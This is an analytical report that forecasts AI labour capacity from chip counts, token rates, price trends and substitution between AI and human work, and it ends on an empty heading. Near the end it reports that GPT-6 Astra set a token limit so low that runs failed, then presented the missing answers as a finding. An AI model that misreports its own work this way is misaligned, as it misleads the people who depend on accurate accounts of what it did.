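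The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient model from a Chinese company. Together they would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers. Elliot Stewart describes nearly 2 billion agents as the upper bound in the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. That is 11 to 58 times the count for frontier models, so the choice of model changes the answer more than most errors in forecasting chip production would. An efficient model may do worse work, in which case a threshold based on this count would need a lower *q* to go with the higher *N*.

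### What one agent amounts to

Agents can run at different speeds, so AA-AgentPerf, the Artificial Analysis test behind the agents-per-megawatt unit, sets a minimum speed. It also limits how long each agent can wait for its first token. According to NVIDIA, the test replays recorded coding jobs, including the pauses while an agent waits for a program to finish, which have a median length of one second.

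The results depend on the jobs the test replays. AA-AgentPerf's requests average about 27,000 tokens, roughly a tenth of the 262,000 in Li's Inference Performance Index. NVIDIA claims that on AA-AgentPerf a GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as an H200 when both run DeepSeek V4 Pro. In Li's index, the advantage is 8 times per chip. A GB300 draws more power than an H200, so NVIDIA's figure implies an even bigger advantage per chip. NVIDIA sells both chips and chose which result to highlight, but a different model and a different speed requirement could account for much of the gap between the two estimates.

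The same uncertainty affects the step from agents to workers. An agent that writes 32 tokens per second, the speed each user got from a busy Vera Rubin system, would write about 19 million tokens a week if it never paused. By Epoch AI's measure, a person's thinking in a working week amounts to about 1.2 million tokens, so the agent would equal 16 people. By the METR measure, GPT-5 needs between 4 million and 40 million tokens to do a week's software work, so the agent would equal between half a person and five people. Li and Bye's figure of 4.2 is near the top of the METR range.

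Li and Bye count hours, though they acknowledge that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of the work varies. Another method accounts for speed by multiplying it by the number of copies. AI 2027 forecast that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. That is 1 million agents, or 50 million human-equivalents after adjusting for speed. Neither figure accounts for how much better a superintelligent AI's thinking would be.

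The memory method also assumes that companies install the chips and use all of them for agents. Epoch AI warns that some of the chips it counts may never run in a data centre, and that older ones wear out. Li and Bye add that slow data-centre construction could delay the hardware. Developers also need chips for training and experiments. In a separate calculation of possible revenue, Li and Bye assumed that only 20% of the compute would serve paying customers. If only that fifth ran agents, 7 million to 34 million agents would run on frontier models, working as many hours as about 30 million to 140 million employees.

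### Copies of a model that doesn't exist yet

Many forecasts estimate how many copies of the first human-level AI its developer could run. They usually start from the chips that trained it, as Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies did. The answer depends on how much computing each copy needs, which forecasters have to assume because nobody has built the system.

Suppose a developer trains such a system in 2030 with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about the largest run that Epoch AI has considered feasible by then. To finish in 100 days, its chips would have to perform 2.3 × 10²² FLOP/s. The table shows how many copies of the system those chips could run at the human thinking speed of 380 words a minute, or about 8.4 tokens per second, under five assumptions.

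| Assumption about running the model | Copies at human thinking speed |
|---|---|
| The cost per token grows as fast as training compute, starting from GPT-3 | 12,000 |
| The cost per token grows with the square root of training compute, starting from GPT-4 | 36 million |
| The cost per token stays at GPT-4's level | 3.6 billion |
| One copy needs as much compute as a brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 23 million |
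| Memory speed sets the limit, and the developer uses about 100 million H100-equivalents | 31 million |

Under the first assumption, a larger training run uses more chips, but each token takes proportionally more computing to generate, so the number of copies never rises above what GPT-3's training chips could have supported. The evidence contradicts this. Aschenbrenner pointed out that GPT-4 cost less to use in mid-2024 than GPT-3 did at its release, though GPT-4 was far more capable.

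Davidson made the second assumption. Under a common rule for training language models, developers split extra compute evenly between a bigger model and more data, so a training run with 100 times as much compute produces a model 10 times larger. He estimated that GPT-4's training chips could run about 300,000 copies of it at 10 tokens per second. A training run with 10,000 times as much compute would produce a model that takes 100 times as much compute to run, so its training chips could run 100 times as many copies.

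Aschenbrenner accepted the rule but argued that better algorithms would offset the rising compute needed to run each copy, because algorithms had been improving about as fast as developers had been adding chips. He estimated about 100 million human-equivalents, soon running at more than ten times human speed. His assumption alone allows a much larger number, because it means the number of copies grows in proportion to compute.

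The last row starts from an estimate, based on SemiAnalysis's account of GPT-4, that an H100 can generate about 256 GPT-4 tokens per second. A model 100 times as large would run about 100 times more slowly. The 256-token figure already allows for slow memory, which limits an H100 to about 15% of its theoretical output. If later chips reached 50% of theirs, the count would rise to about 100 million. Unlike the other rows, this one counts all the chips a leading company might have in 2030, not only those used for training.

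All the rows based on tokens assume that the AI needs no more tokens than a person. GPT-5 needed between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as a person on METR's tasks. If that were still true in 2030, Davidson's assumption would give 1 million to 11 million human-equivalents instead of 36 million. The effect could also be larger, because developers can make a weaker model perform at a human level by letting it reason for longer. The first human-level AI would then arrive sooner, but fewer copies of it could run.

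### One company's chips or the world's

The other disagreement is about which chips to count. One reason to count only the training chips is that rival companies would be using the rest. Another is that a government that built the system might refuse to run it on machines it didn't control. Developers also have to keep some chips for training the next model.

Competition may work the other way, though. A company with an AI that could do any remote job could earn a salary's worth of revenue from a small amount of compute. It could pay more for rented chips than almost any other customer, and use the profits to rent still more. If two companies had such an AI, they would bid against each other, but the chips would run human-level AI whichever company won. If the model's parameters leaked, anyone with suitable chips could run it.

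Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects even to counting the training chips, calling it "irregular" to assume that a developer will train an AI researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of copies on the same machines. If the aim is to improve the AI further, new experiments and training runs will need chips too. The magazine also points out that cloud companies build most of their data centres to serve paying customers, so these are unlikely to be available for research.

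The choice of how much computing to count matters more than many of the assumptions about running costs. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers was based on 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 15 workers for each. At the same ratio, all 1.1 million of OpenAI's H100-equivalents would give 16 million workers. The world's total, which The Decoder reported as more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, would give about 220 million workers.

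The world's chips are the better choice for a dominance threshold, because the threshold concerns how much thinking AI does in total, which shouldn't change when a company rents its chips to a competitor. The training chips are a better guide to the first few months after one developer succeeds, or to a government project that keeps its model on its own machines. With either count, the forecaster has to subtract the chips that are busy with training or with other kinds of AI, such as systems that choose advertisements.

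### Why the methods disagree

The table compares the methods by how many eight-hour workers one H100-equivalent equals under each. The first four rows use the chips that OpenAI ran for its users in 2025. The last two assume that the world will have about 130 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, based on 2.6-fold annual growth.

| Method | Workers per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|
| Brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 0.7 (0.007 to 70 across Carlsmith's range) |
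| Tokens, at human thinking speed | 165 |
| Tokens, from METR's software tasks | 5 to 50 |
| Epoch AI's combined estimate | 15 (0.8 to 600) |
| Agents in memory, frontier models | 1 to 5 |
| Agents in memory, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60 |

These figures are rough. For example, the token rows are based on people working every day of the week, while the agent rows are based on a 40-hour week. Correcting that would raise the token figures by 40%, a small change compared with the differences between the methods.

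The brain row is uncertain because nobody knows how much of the brain's activity counts as computing, and measuring AI can't help answer that. The uncertainty in the other rows is about how much AI activity it takes to finish a piece of work, which people can measure.

The agent rows are lower than the token rows partly because they describe different models and longer jobs. An agent in 2026 keeps a long record of its work in memory and rereads it at every step, while Epoch AI's 2025 estimate assumed messages of about 4,000 tokens. Newer frontier models may also be larger than GPT-5. AI isn't necessarily becoming less efficient, even though the estimates give fewer workers per chip for 2027 than for 2025, because an agent that can work alone for hours may do work that GPT-5 couldn't.

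None of these rows describes physical work. An estimate based on thinking speed gives a translator and a roofer the same 240,000 tokens a day, although most of a roofer's work isn't done in words. A machine doing a roofer's job would have to interpret camera images many times a second. If its model turned each image into 250 tokens and processed ten images a second, it would read 2,500 tokens per second, about 300 times the rate at which a person thinks in words. Chips read tokens faster than they write them, so the job wouldn't take 300 times as much chip time as drafting letters, but it would probably take much more.

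Moravec's 1990s figures for the retina and for sums done by hand differ in the same way. Epoch AI says that in GATE, a model of AI's effect on the economy, the computing needed can vary substantially from one task to another too. A single conversion rate is therefore an average over some mix of tasks. A rate based on software work, where AI agents have had the most practice, will overstate AI's total if the threshold compares AI with all workers.

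### A measurement that would narrow the range

The most useful measurement would be how much computing AI needs to complete ordinary work tasks whose human working time is known. For one task,

tokens per human hour = tokens per attempt ÷ (success rate × hours a person takes).

Suppose an analyst takes two hours to write a report, and an agent uses 600,000 tokens per attempt and produces an acceptable report half the time. The agent uses an average of 1.2 million tokens per acceptable report, which is 600,000 for each hour of the analyst's work, or 4.8 million for an eight-hour day. Someone also has to check each attempt. If a check takes 15 minutes, each acceptable report requires half an hour of checking on average, so the agent replaces only an hour and a half of work and the rate rises to 800,000 tokens per hour.

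METR's tests come close to this, but they cover only software, and even there GPT-5's token use varied tenfold on tasks that take a person the same time. Epoch AI has published a proposal to test AI on tasks that people regularly do in their jobs and to repeat the tests as models improve. Its author tried it on his own job. The scores are subjective because a person has to judge whether each result is good enough, but most employers judge work that way too. If the testers also recorded tokens and human working time, the results would give a conversion rate for each occupation.

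Recording chip time would be better still, because the number of tokens a chip can generate depends heavily on the length of the job. Estimates of that number from a chip's specifications can be far off, as the test on Kimi K3 showed. Developers already know how long their chips spend on each request.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic know how many tokens their models generate, but Epoch AI had to infer OpenAI's total, and its calculation from chips left a tenfold range. Most of that range would disappear if the companies published the number of tokens their models write each day, separately from those they read or reread. Converting tokens into human workers would still require the task measurements, because Epoch AI's estimates of the tokens that equal a day's work range from 240,000 to 8 million, a 33-fold difference.

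## How the comparison group and the growth rate move the date

Forecasters who agree on a conversion rate could still date AI's dominance years apart, because they may compare AI with different groups of people. The number of years between the dates that two definitions give depends on how fast AI grows.

### The same agents against different people

The 171 million agents at the top of Li and Bye's range for frontier models would supply 28.7 billion hours of thinking a week if they ran 168 hours a week and each worked as fast and as well as a person.

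The human side of the comparison assumes that 8.3 billion people are awake for 16 hours a day, that 3.6 billion of them work 40 hours a week, and that 9 million of those workers are researchers. The table gives AI's capability share in each case, and the last column repeats the calculation with 33 million agents, the low end of Li and Bye's range.

| Comparison group | Human hours a week | AI's share, 171 million agents | AI's share, 33 million agents |
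|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all waking hours | 930 billion | 3% | 0.6% |
| Workers, all waking hours | 403 billion | 7% | 1% |
| Workers, paid hours | 144 billion | 17% | 4% |
| Researchers, paid hours | 0.36 billion | 99% | 94% |

The same 171 million agents supply 3% of total hours if the comparison group is everyone and 99% if it is only researchers. The number of agents matters much less than the choice of group. Going from 33 million to 171 million agents raises the ratio of AI hours to human hours about fivefold, while going from everyone to researchers raises it about 2,600-fold.

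The headcounts are rounded, but errors in them hardly affect the result. If the number of workers is 10% too high or too low, AI's share of paid hours stays between 15% and 18%. Leaving out children, about a quarter of the world's population, raises AI's share of all waking hours only from 3% to 4%.

The choice between paid and waking hours matters more, because counting all of workers' waking hours cuts AI's share from 17% to 7%. Waking hours suit a threshold based on capacity.

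Another problem with the comparison with researchers is that it counts every agent, although most would be doing other work, such as writing software or answering customers. A fair comparison would count only the agents that do research. About 2.1 million agents running nonstop would match the hours of all 9 million researchers. That is 1.3% of the 171 million agents, or 6.5% of the 33 million. Whether AI reaches parity in research therefore depends on how companies assign their agents, which can't be determined from a count of chips.

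### Turning a factor into years

Suppose two forecasters track the same quantity, such as the number of agents that the world's chips can run, but one of them requires *G* times as much of it before calling AI dominant. The quantity grows *g*-fold a year. On the day that AI meets the easier definition, the quantity has some value *X*, and *d* years later it is *X* × *g*ᵈ. AI meets the harder definition when

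*X* × *g*ᵈ = *G* × *X*.

*X* cancels, leaving *g*ᵈ = *G*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the delay:

*d* = ln *G* ÷ ln *g*.

Because *X* cancels, forecasters can calculate the gap between the dates when AI meets two definitions without knowing either date or how much AI there is today.

The formula also gives the gap between the dates produced by two conversion rates. In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, the thinking-speed method gives about 690 times as many workers as the brain method. The combined peak speed of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The natural logarithm of 690 is 6.54 and that of 2.6 is 0.96, so the two methods would put the same threshold 6.8 years apart. At the 4.6-fold growth of Li's index, the gap would be 4.3 years. The brains in this comparison run around the clock, and allowing for that cuts the factor to 230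 and the gaps to 5.7 and 3.6 years.

When growth is faster, the definitions give dates fewer years apart, because each year of growth covers more of the factor between the definitions. The next table applies the formula to five growth rates. Besides Li's, it uses two from *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They estimate that computing per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, which is roughly how fast the stock of chips would eventually grow if companies stopped raising their spending. They also estimate that "effective compute", which includes gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. The remaining rate, 3.3-fold a year, is the average growth of AI computing capacity since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

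| Growth per year | Researchers' paid hours or everyone's waking hours (factor of 2,600) | Thinking speed or brain (factor of 690) | Workers' paid hours or everyone's waking hours (factor of 6.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 19 years | 16 years | 4.6 years |
| 2.6-fold | 8.2 years | 6.8 years | 2.0 years |
| 3.3-fold | 6.6 years | 5.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 4.6-fold | 5.1 years | 4.3 years | 1.2 years |
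| 10-fold | 3.4 years | 2.8 years | 0.8 years |

All of these delays assume constant growth, but growth in the chip stock may already be slowing. The stock grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, below Emberson's average of 3.3-fold. Epoch AI estimates that additions to the stock grow 2.5-fold a year, and the stock's growth rate eventually matches that of its additions.

If growth keeps slowing, the choice of definition can determine whether AI ever meets the threshold. Suppose capacity grows 2.6-fold in the first year, and the logarithm of the annual growth factor then halves every year, so that capacity grows 1.6-fold in the second year and 1.3-fold in the third. Capacity would never reach seven times its starting level. The 171 million agents would multiply fivefold during the third year, enough to match workers' paid hours, but they would never reach the 32-fold increase needed to match everyone's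 waking hours.

Genewein and colleagues discuss a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better AI. In theory, this loop could make the growth rate itself rise, and the dates given by different definitions would then be months apart instead of years. They add that natural limits usually slow such growth long before it becomes infinite, but that nobody knows when the slowdown would come for AI research.

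### Evidence from prices

Prices reflect better software as well as better chips, so several researchers have used them to measure how quickly AI is becoming more plentiful.

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, at different dates since 2023. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Holding the score fixed is meant to keep improvements in quality from hiding the fall in price. The price of reaching a given score fell about 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold per year.

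The rate at which AI gets cheaper varies with the test and with how long ago a model first reached a given score. A summary of Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) gives annual falls in cost of 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The cost of reaching a score falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up.

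The slowdown affects any forecast that starts from human-level AI, because the right rate depends on how long ago AI reached that level. If spending on AI stayed flat and the amount of work it bought grew only because prices fell, the 690-fold gap between the brain and thinking-speed methods would close in 1.5 years at the early rate, 2.5 years at the average rate, and 4.2 years at the later rate.

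In the report's most striking example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, fell 725-fold in less than eighteen months. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could reach that score for about 30 cents a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna later matched it for 0.04 cents. The example is not typical, because the cost fell about 80-fold a year, six times the average rate.

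Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes other limits. Epoch AI extrapolated the trend before 2023 from later data and outside research. Developers can also train models to do well on particular tests. Epoch AI randomised parts of some tests to prevent this, and prices fell faster on the tests without that protection, which suggests that some of the measured fall comes from tuning. Prices also fall unevenly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, the price barely changed from 2025 until mid-2026 and then dropped sharply. The delay formula assumes steady growth, so it can be wrong by years for a threshold that falls on a plateau.

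Prices may also fall because AI companies sell at a loss. Nils Lehr raised this in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article and suggested adding the companies' operating losses to the price. He expected this to make the fall much slower.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far smaller decline. He collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and adjusted them for quality using benchmark scores. The adjusted price fell 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, roughly halving each year. A log point is a unit of natural logarithm, so 0.73 can be used directly as ln *g* in the delay formula. With flat spending, the 690-fold gap would then last nine years. Roodman's 13-fold fall is 2.56 log points, three and a half times as fast. The results probably differ partly because Roodman follows the cheapest model to reach a score, while Zhu follows prices across the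 market.

Zhu's figure is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When he removed those whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but his estimate of the annual price change moved by 0.49 log points. A shift that large could make the nine-year gap as short as about 5 years or as long as about 27.

Zhu also calculated the price of a completed task, which is closer to the figure needed for a threshold based on human-equivalents. That price stopped falling over the period he could measure. Tokens kept getting cheaper, but reasoning models used more of them per task because they write out long chains of working before they answer. Roodman's method should account for the extra tokens, since it measures the full cost of reaching a score. So the disagreement is partly about whether buyers use the cheapest model that can do a job or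 a newer one that generates more tokens per task.

### Effective compute, and counting a gain twice

Genewein and colleagues calculate their growth rate by multiplying three yearly changes. Computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms need a third as much computing for the same result. The product is 11.25-fold growth per year, which they round down to ten.

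At that rate, effective compute would grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade and ten-billion-fold in ten years. For each copy of an AI that can run today, the world could then run ten billion, which is more than the number of people. Genewein and colleagues present this as a hypothetical, and note that more advanced models may need much more compute per copy and that developers may use a large part of the extra compute for research.

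Tenfold a year may not be as conservative as they intend. Their figures for hardware and spending imply that the stock of chips grows 3.75-fold a year, well above the latest figure of 2.6-fold. Using 2.6 and keeping their threefold gain in algorithms gives 7.8-fold a year. Over ten years that is about 800-million-fold, a twelfth of the growth at tenfold a year. But they also cite research that puts the gain in algorithms at sixfold. With their own chip growth, this gives 22.5-fold a year, close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of 25-fold for AI research effort.

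Their projection depends less on investment than it may seem. If spending on chips stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The 690-fold gap amounts to 4.7 years at that rate, so a halt in spending growth alone wouldn't make the choice of definition matter as much as the 1.5-fold row of the table suggests.

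Anyone who has both a price trend and a chip trend might multiply them, and 13 times 2.6 would give 34-fold growth a year. This overstates growth because better hardware is part of both numbers. It adds computing power to the stock of chips, and it also makes each answer cheaper. If profit margins stay the same, there are two correct ways to calculate growth:

growth in AI work = growth in chips × gain in algorithms

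growth in AI work = growth in spending × fall in price.

With Genewein and colleagues' figures, chips grow 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75-fold a year and the price falls 1.5 × 3 = 4.5-fold. The first formula gives 3.75 × 3 and the second gives 2.5 × 4.5, both of which equal 11.25. Multiplying 3.75 by 4.5 gives about 17 because it counts the 1.5-fold hardware gain twice. After five years, the result would be 7.6 times too high.

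Price trends also reflect changes in profit margins and more efficient ways of serving many users at once. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) built a large dataset of what it costs to run benchmarks and found that the price of a fixed score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Hardware and algorithms, at 4.5-fold, account for most of that fall, but leave a factor of almost three in Roodman's 13-fold unexplained. Any part of the fall that comes from companies cutting margins to win customers must eventually end, because no company can keep selling further and further below its costs.

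If Zhu is right that the price of a completed task has stopped falling, the second formula gives much slower growth. Completed work would then grow only as fast as spending, about 2.5-fold a year by Genewein and colleagues' figure.

A single company's growth is an equally poor substitute for growth in the world total. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of this growth comes from renting chips that other customers would otherwise have used, which adds nothing to the world's supply.

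### Moving the cut-off

Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90%, which takes nine times as much AI if people's amount stays fixed, delays the date by 2.3 years at 2.6-fold growth, 1.4 years at 4.6-fold and 11 months at tenfold. For any two cut-offs *s*₁ and *s*₂, the factor is

*G* = [*s*₂ / (1 − *s*₂)] ÷ [*s*₁ / (1 − *s*₁)].

Raising the cut-off from 50% to 75% of the total requires three times as much AI, which takes 14 months if AI grows 2.6-fold a year. Raising it from 50% to 99% requires 99 times as much, which takes 4.8 years. Cut-offs near the middle therefore give similar dates, while a cut-off near 100% adds years.

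The amount of work people do may not stay fixed. If AI took over a third of the hours that people now work, and they did no other work instead, AI would need to do only six times as much work as people do now to reach 90% of all work. This effect disappears if the threshold counts everyone's waking hours, because people who lose their jobs are still awake and thinking.

### Testing the end of 2028

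Altman's forecast, that data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than everything outside them by the end of 2028, leaves time for one more year of growth after the chips in Li and Bye's estimate ship. Testing it with their numbers requires six assumptions:

1. "Intellectual capacity" means hours of thinking at a human standard, whether or not anyone has a use for them.
2. AI outside data centres, on phones and in cars, is too small to matter.
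3. Manufacturers ship all the memory that Li and Bye project, and data centres have it running by the end of 2027.
4. Capacity grows between 2.6-fold and 4.6-fold in 2028.
5. The chips run agents day and night, with none kept back for training or research.
6. AI can do some version of everything that people think about, so that one average can stand for its quality.

The table shows how many hours of human thinking one hour of an agent's work would then have to equal for AI to reach 50%.

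| Comparison group | 171 million agents, 4.6-fold growth | 171 million, 2.6-fold | 33 million, 4.6-fold | 33 million, 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all waking hours | 7 | 12 | 36 | 65 |
| Workers, paid hours | 1.1 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 10 |

If the comparison group is everyone, the forecast fails unless an hour of an agent's work is worth at least seven hours of a person's. By the measure based on METR's software tasks, an hour of work from an agent that writes 32 tokens per second is worth about 7 to 70 minutes of a person's. Counting tokens at human thinking speed gives just under four hours, which is still too few. If the comparison is only with workers' paid hours, the forecast could hold, but only if almost every assumption favours it.

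Even one hour of human work per agent hour is generous for today's models. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The sixth assumption is doubtful too. Epoch AI noted that people can still do many tasks that AI can't do with any amount of computing, though it expects counts of digital workers to mean more as the number of those tasks falls.

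The fifth assumption also matters a lot. If only 20% of the chips ran agents, every number in the table would be five times higher, and each agent hour would have to be worth more than five hours of human work just to match workers' paid hours.

More efficient models are one thing that could rescue the forecast. If the chips ran Li and Bye's 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents instead, and that number grew 4.6-fold in a year, each hour of an agent's work would need to be worth only about 38 minutes of a person's to match everyone's waking hours. But nobody has shown that an efficient model comes that close to an average person across everything people think about.

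The other is superintelligence, which Altman made a condition of his forecast. If models reason much better than people, an hour of an agent's work could be worth far more than seven hours of a person's. Speed alone would help less, because a chip that runs each agent faster usually runs fewer of them.

Without either, the delay formula gives a later date. If an hour of an agent's work is worth exactly one of a person's, the other assumptions hold, and capacity keeps growing at the same rates after 2028, AI would match everyone's waking hours between the spring of 2030 and the spring of 2033, a range that includes Musk's 2031. It would match workers' paid hours between January 2029 and the spring of 2031. If an hour of an agent's work is worth only a tenth of a person's, all these dates come 1.5 years later at 4.6-fold growth and 2.4 years later at 2.6-fold growth.

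## Whether counted capacity becomes work done

Every date calculated so far comes from adding AI's hours to people's, which assumes the two are interchangeable once *q* has corrected for quality. A supermarket can add two cashiers' hours this way, but not a cashier's and a delivery driver's, because extra cashiers can't fill the shelves if nothing is delivered.

AI work can substitute for human work or depend on it. The growth model in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds human and AI work together within a task, such as translating a contract, but not across tasks. A shortage of people for one essential task can therefore hold back output however much AI does of the others. This means the capability share is sound for a single task, but for a whole economy it needs a further assumption about how well a surplus of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another.

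### How easily AI replaces people

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily employers can replace human work with AI work. If AI work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, employers use σ% more AI work for each hour of human work. If the two are perfect substitutes, σ is infinite, because employers switch entirely to whichever is cheaper. For taxis and taxi drivers, σ is close to zero, because a cheaper taxi still needs one driver.

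The standard formula gives AI and people equal weights here, with *A* and *H* for their amounts of work:

output = (½*A*ʳ + ½*H*ʳ)¹ᐟʳ, where *r* = 1 − 1/σ.

AI's share of that output is

*A*ʳ / (*A*ʳ + *H*ʳ).

If ten units of AI labour and one of human labour are perfect substitutes, *r* is 1 and AI's share is 10/(10 + 1), or 91%, the same as its capability share. With the same quantities at σ = 1, *r* is 0, and because 10 to the power of zero is 1, the share is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. At σ = 0.5, *r* is −1 and the share is 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or 9%.

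| σ | AI's share of output | Output, if one unit of each gives 1 | Output with unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 91% | 5.5 | unlimited |
| 2 | 76% | 4.3 | unlimited |
| 1 | 50% | 3.2 | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 9% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 1.26 | 1.26 |

"Share of output" means the fraction of output that employers would pay for AI work if they paid for each kind of work according to what one more unit would add. At σ = 0.5, AI's share is small because AI work is so plentiful that another unit adds very little. AI is still essential, because output in this formula falls to zero if either AI or people are missing.

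A threshold based on share of output can therefore give odd results. If σ is below 1, AI's share is 50% when the AI and human amounts are equal and falls as AI grows, so AI could pass a capability share of 90% while its share of output dropped below 10%. If σ is above 1, AI's share of output rises as AI grows, but more slowly than if AI and human work were perfect substitutes. At σ = 2, AI needs 81 units for each human unit to supply 90% of output, compared with nine for perfect substitutes. At 2.6-fold annual growth, going from 50% to 90% would take 4.6 years instead of 2.3.

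### Code written and code released

Software offers the best evidence on σ, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves records at every stage. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft's internal records and public activity to find when each developer first adopted an AI tool, and compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. Comparing developers within the same year would have been misleading, because many who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately.

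The table gives their estimates for developers who use all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, and a pull request is a developer's request that colleagues accept changes into the main program. If the estimates are right, the last column gives the fraction of each total that would not exist without the tools.

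| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI | Fraction due to AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 94% |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 74% |
| Commits | 2.8 | 64% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 60% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 33% |
| Releases | 1.3 | 23% |

For these developers, AI would pass a 50% threshold if measured by lines of code, commits or pull requests, but not by releases. The headline 180% increase in coding activity refers to commits, while releases rose only 30%.

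Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by describing software development as a chain of stages. People still have to review code before they merge it and launch the finished product, so code that is written faster waits in a queue. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. At that value, the formula above implies that ten times as much AI would raise output by about a quarter, and further increases would add almost nothing.

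Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores or on SourceForge, although most of these marketplaces gained new apps faster than before. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether users need time to find them.

The estimate of 0.25 is an imperfect guide to the wider economy. The study wasn't randomised, so developers who adopt AI may differ from the comparison group in ways that matching misses, though the comparisons showed no difference in trends before adoption. It excludes most software that companies write for internal use and measures quality only indirectly. Software is also where AI is most advanced, so σ elsewhere could be lower still.

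Over a longer period σ may be higher, because organisations can rearrange their work. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recalls that factory owners first used electricity by replacing the steam engine with a generator, which didn't work well. Electric power could go wherever a machine needed it, but it took about 40 years to develop the factory layouts and working practices that made the most of this. Narayanan expects AI to need the same slow reorganisation and doubts that agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers. If he is right, today's σ is a reasonable guide for forecasts to 2028 but a poor one for the 2040s.

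### Work that meets an employer's standard

In a survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five US workers said AI now does some tasks they once gave to a coworker or contractor. For whole jobs, the question is whether AI's output is good enough to use without a person fixing it, which Epoch AI has been testing on its own work.

The tests extend a trial that the researcher Anson Ho ran on his own job, in which AI failed every task. They cover work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. The models have to find the relevant background, use tools and produce something usable, and graders mark the result against criteria that would also apply to an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch AI would be content to hand the task over to the model.

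*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. That score is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back all of the work. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that needed judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

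Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that all six models in Epoch AI's November test also fell short.

Putting 0.65 into the capability-share formula as *q* would be a mistake. Suppose a report has to satisfy ten criteria and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the rest. It would meet all ten in about 1.3% of attempts. At 95% per criterion, it would succeed in 60% of attempts. Small gains near the top of the scale can therefore greatly reduce how often the model needs a person's help.

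Other tests show a similar gap between partial and complete success. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, gives models weeks-long projects that draw on thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria but satisfied all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index (Jones 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). Later models have surely done better.

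Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks and concluded that their tasks are too self-contained for even a high score to show that AI could do a whole job, which also involves finding out what the task is.

AI takes over a task completely when its work meets the required standard. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Adding AI's hours to people's is reasonable for charts, but people have to fix AI's work on the rest of the test, so more AI output there means more work for them.

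### Anthropic's measurements of its own research

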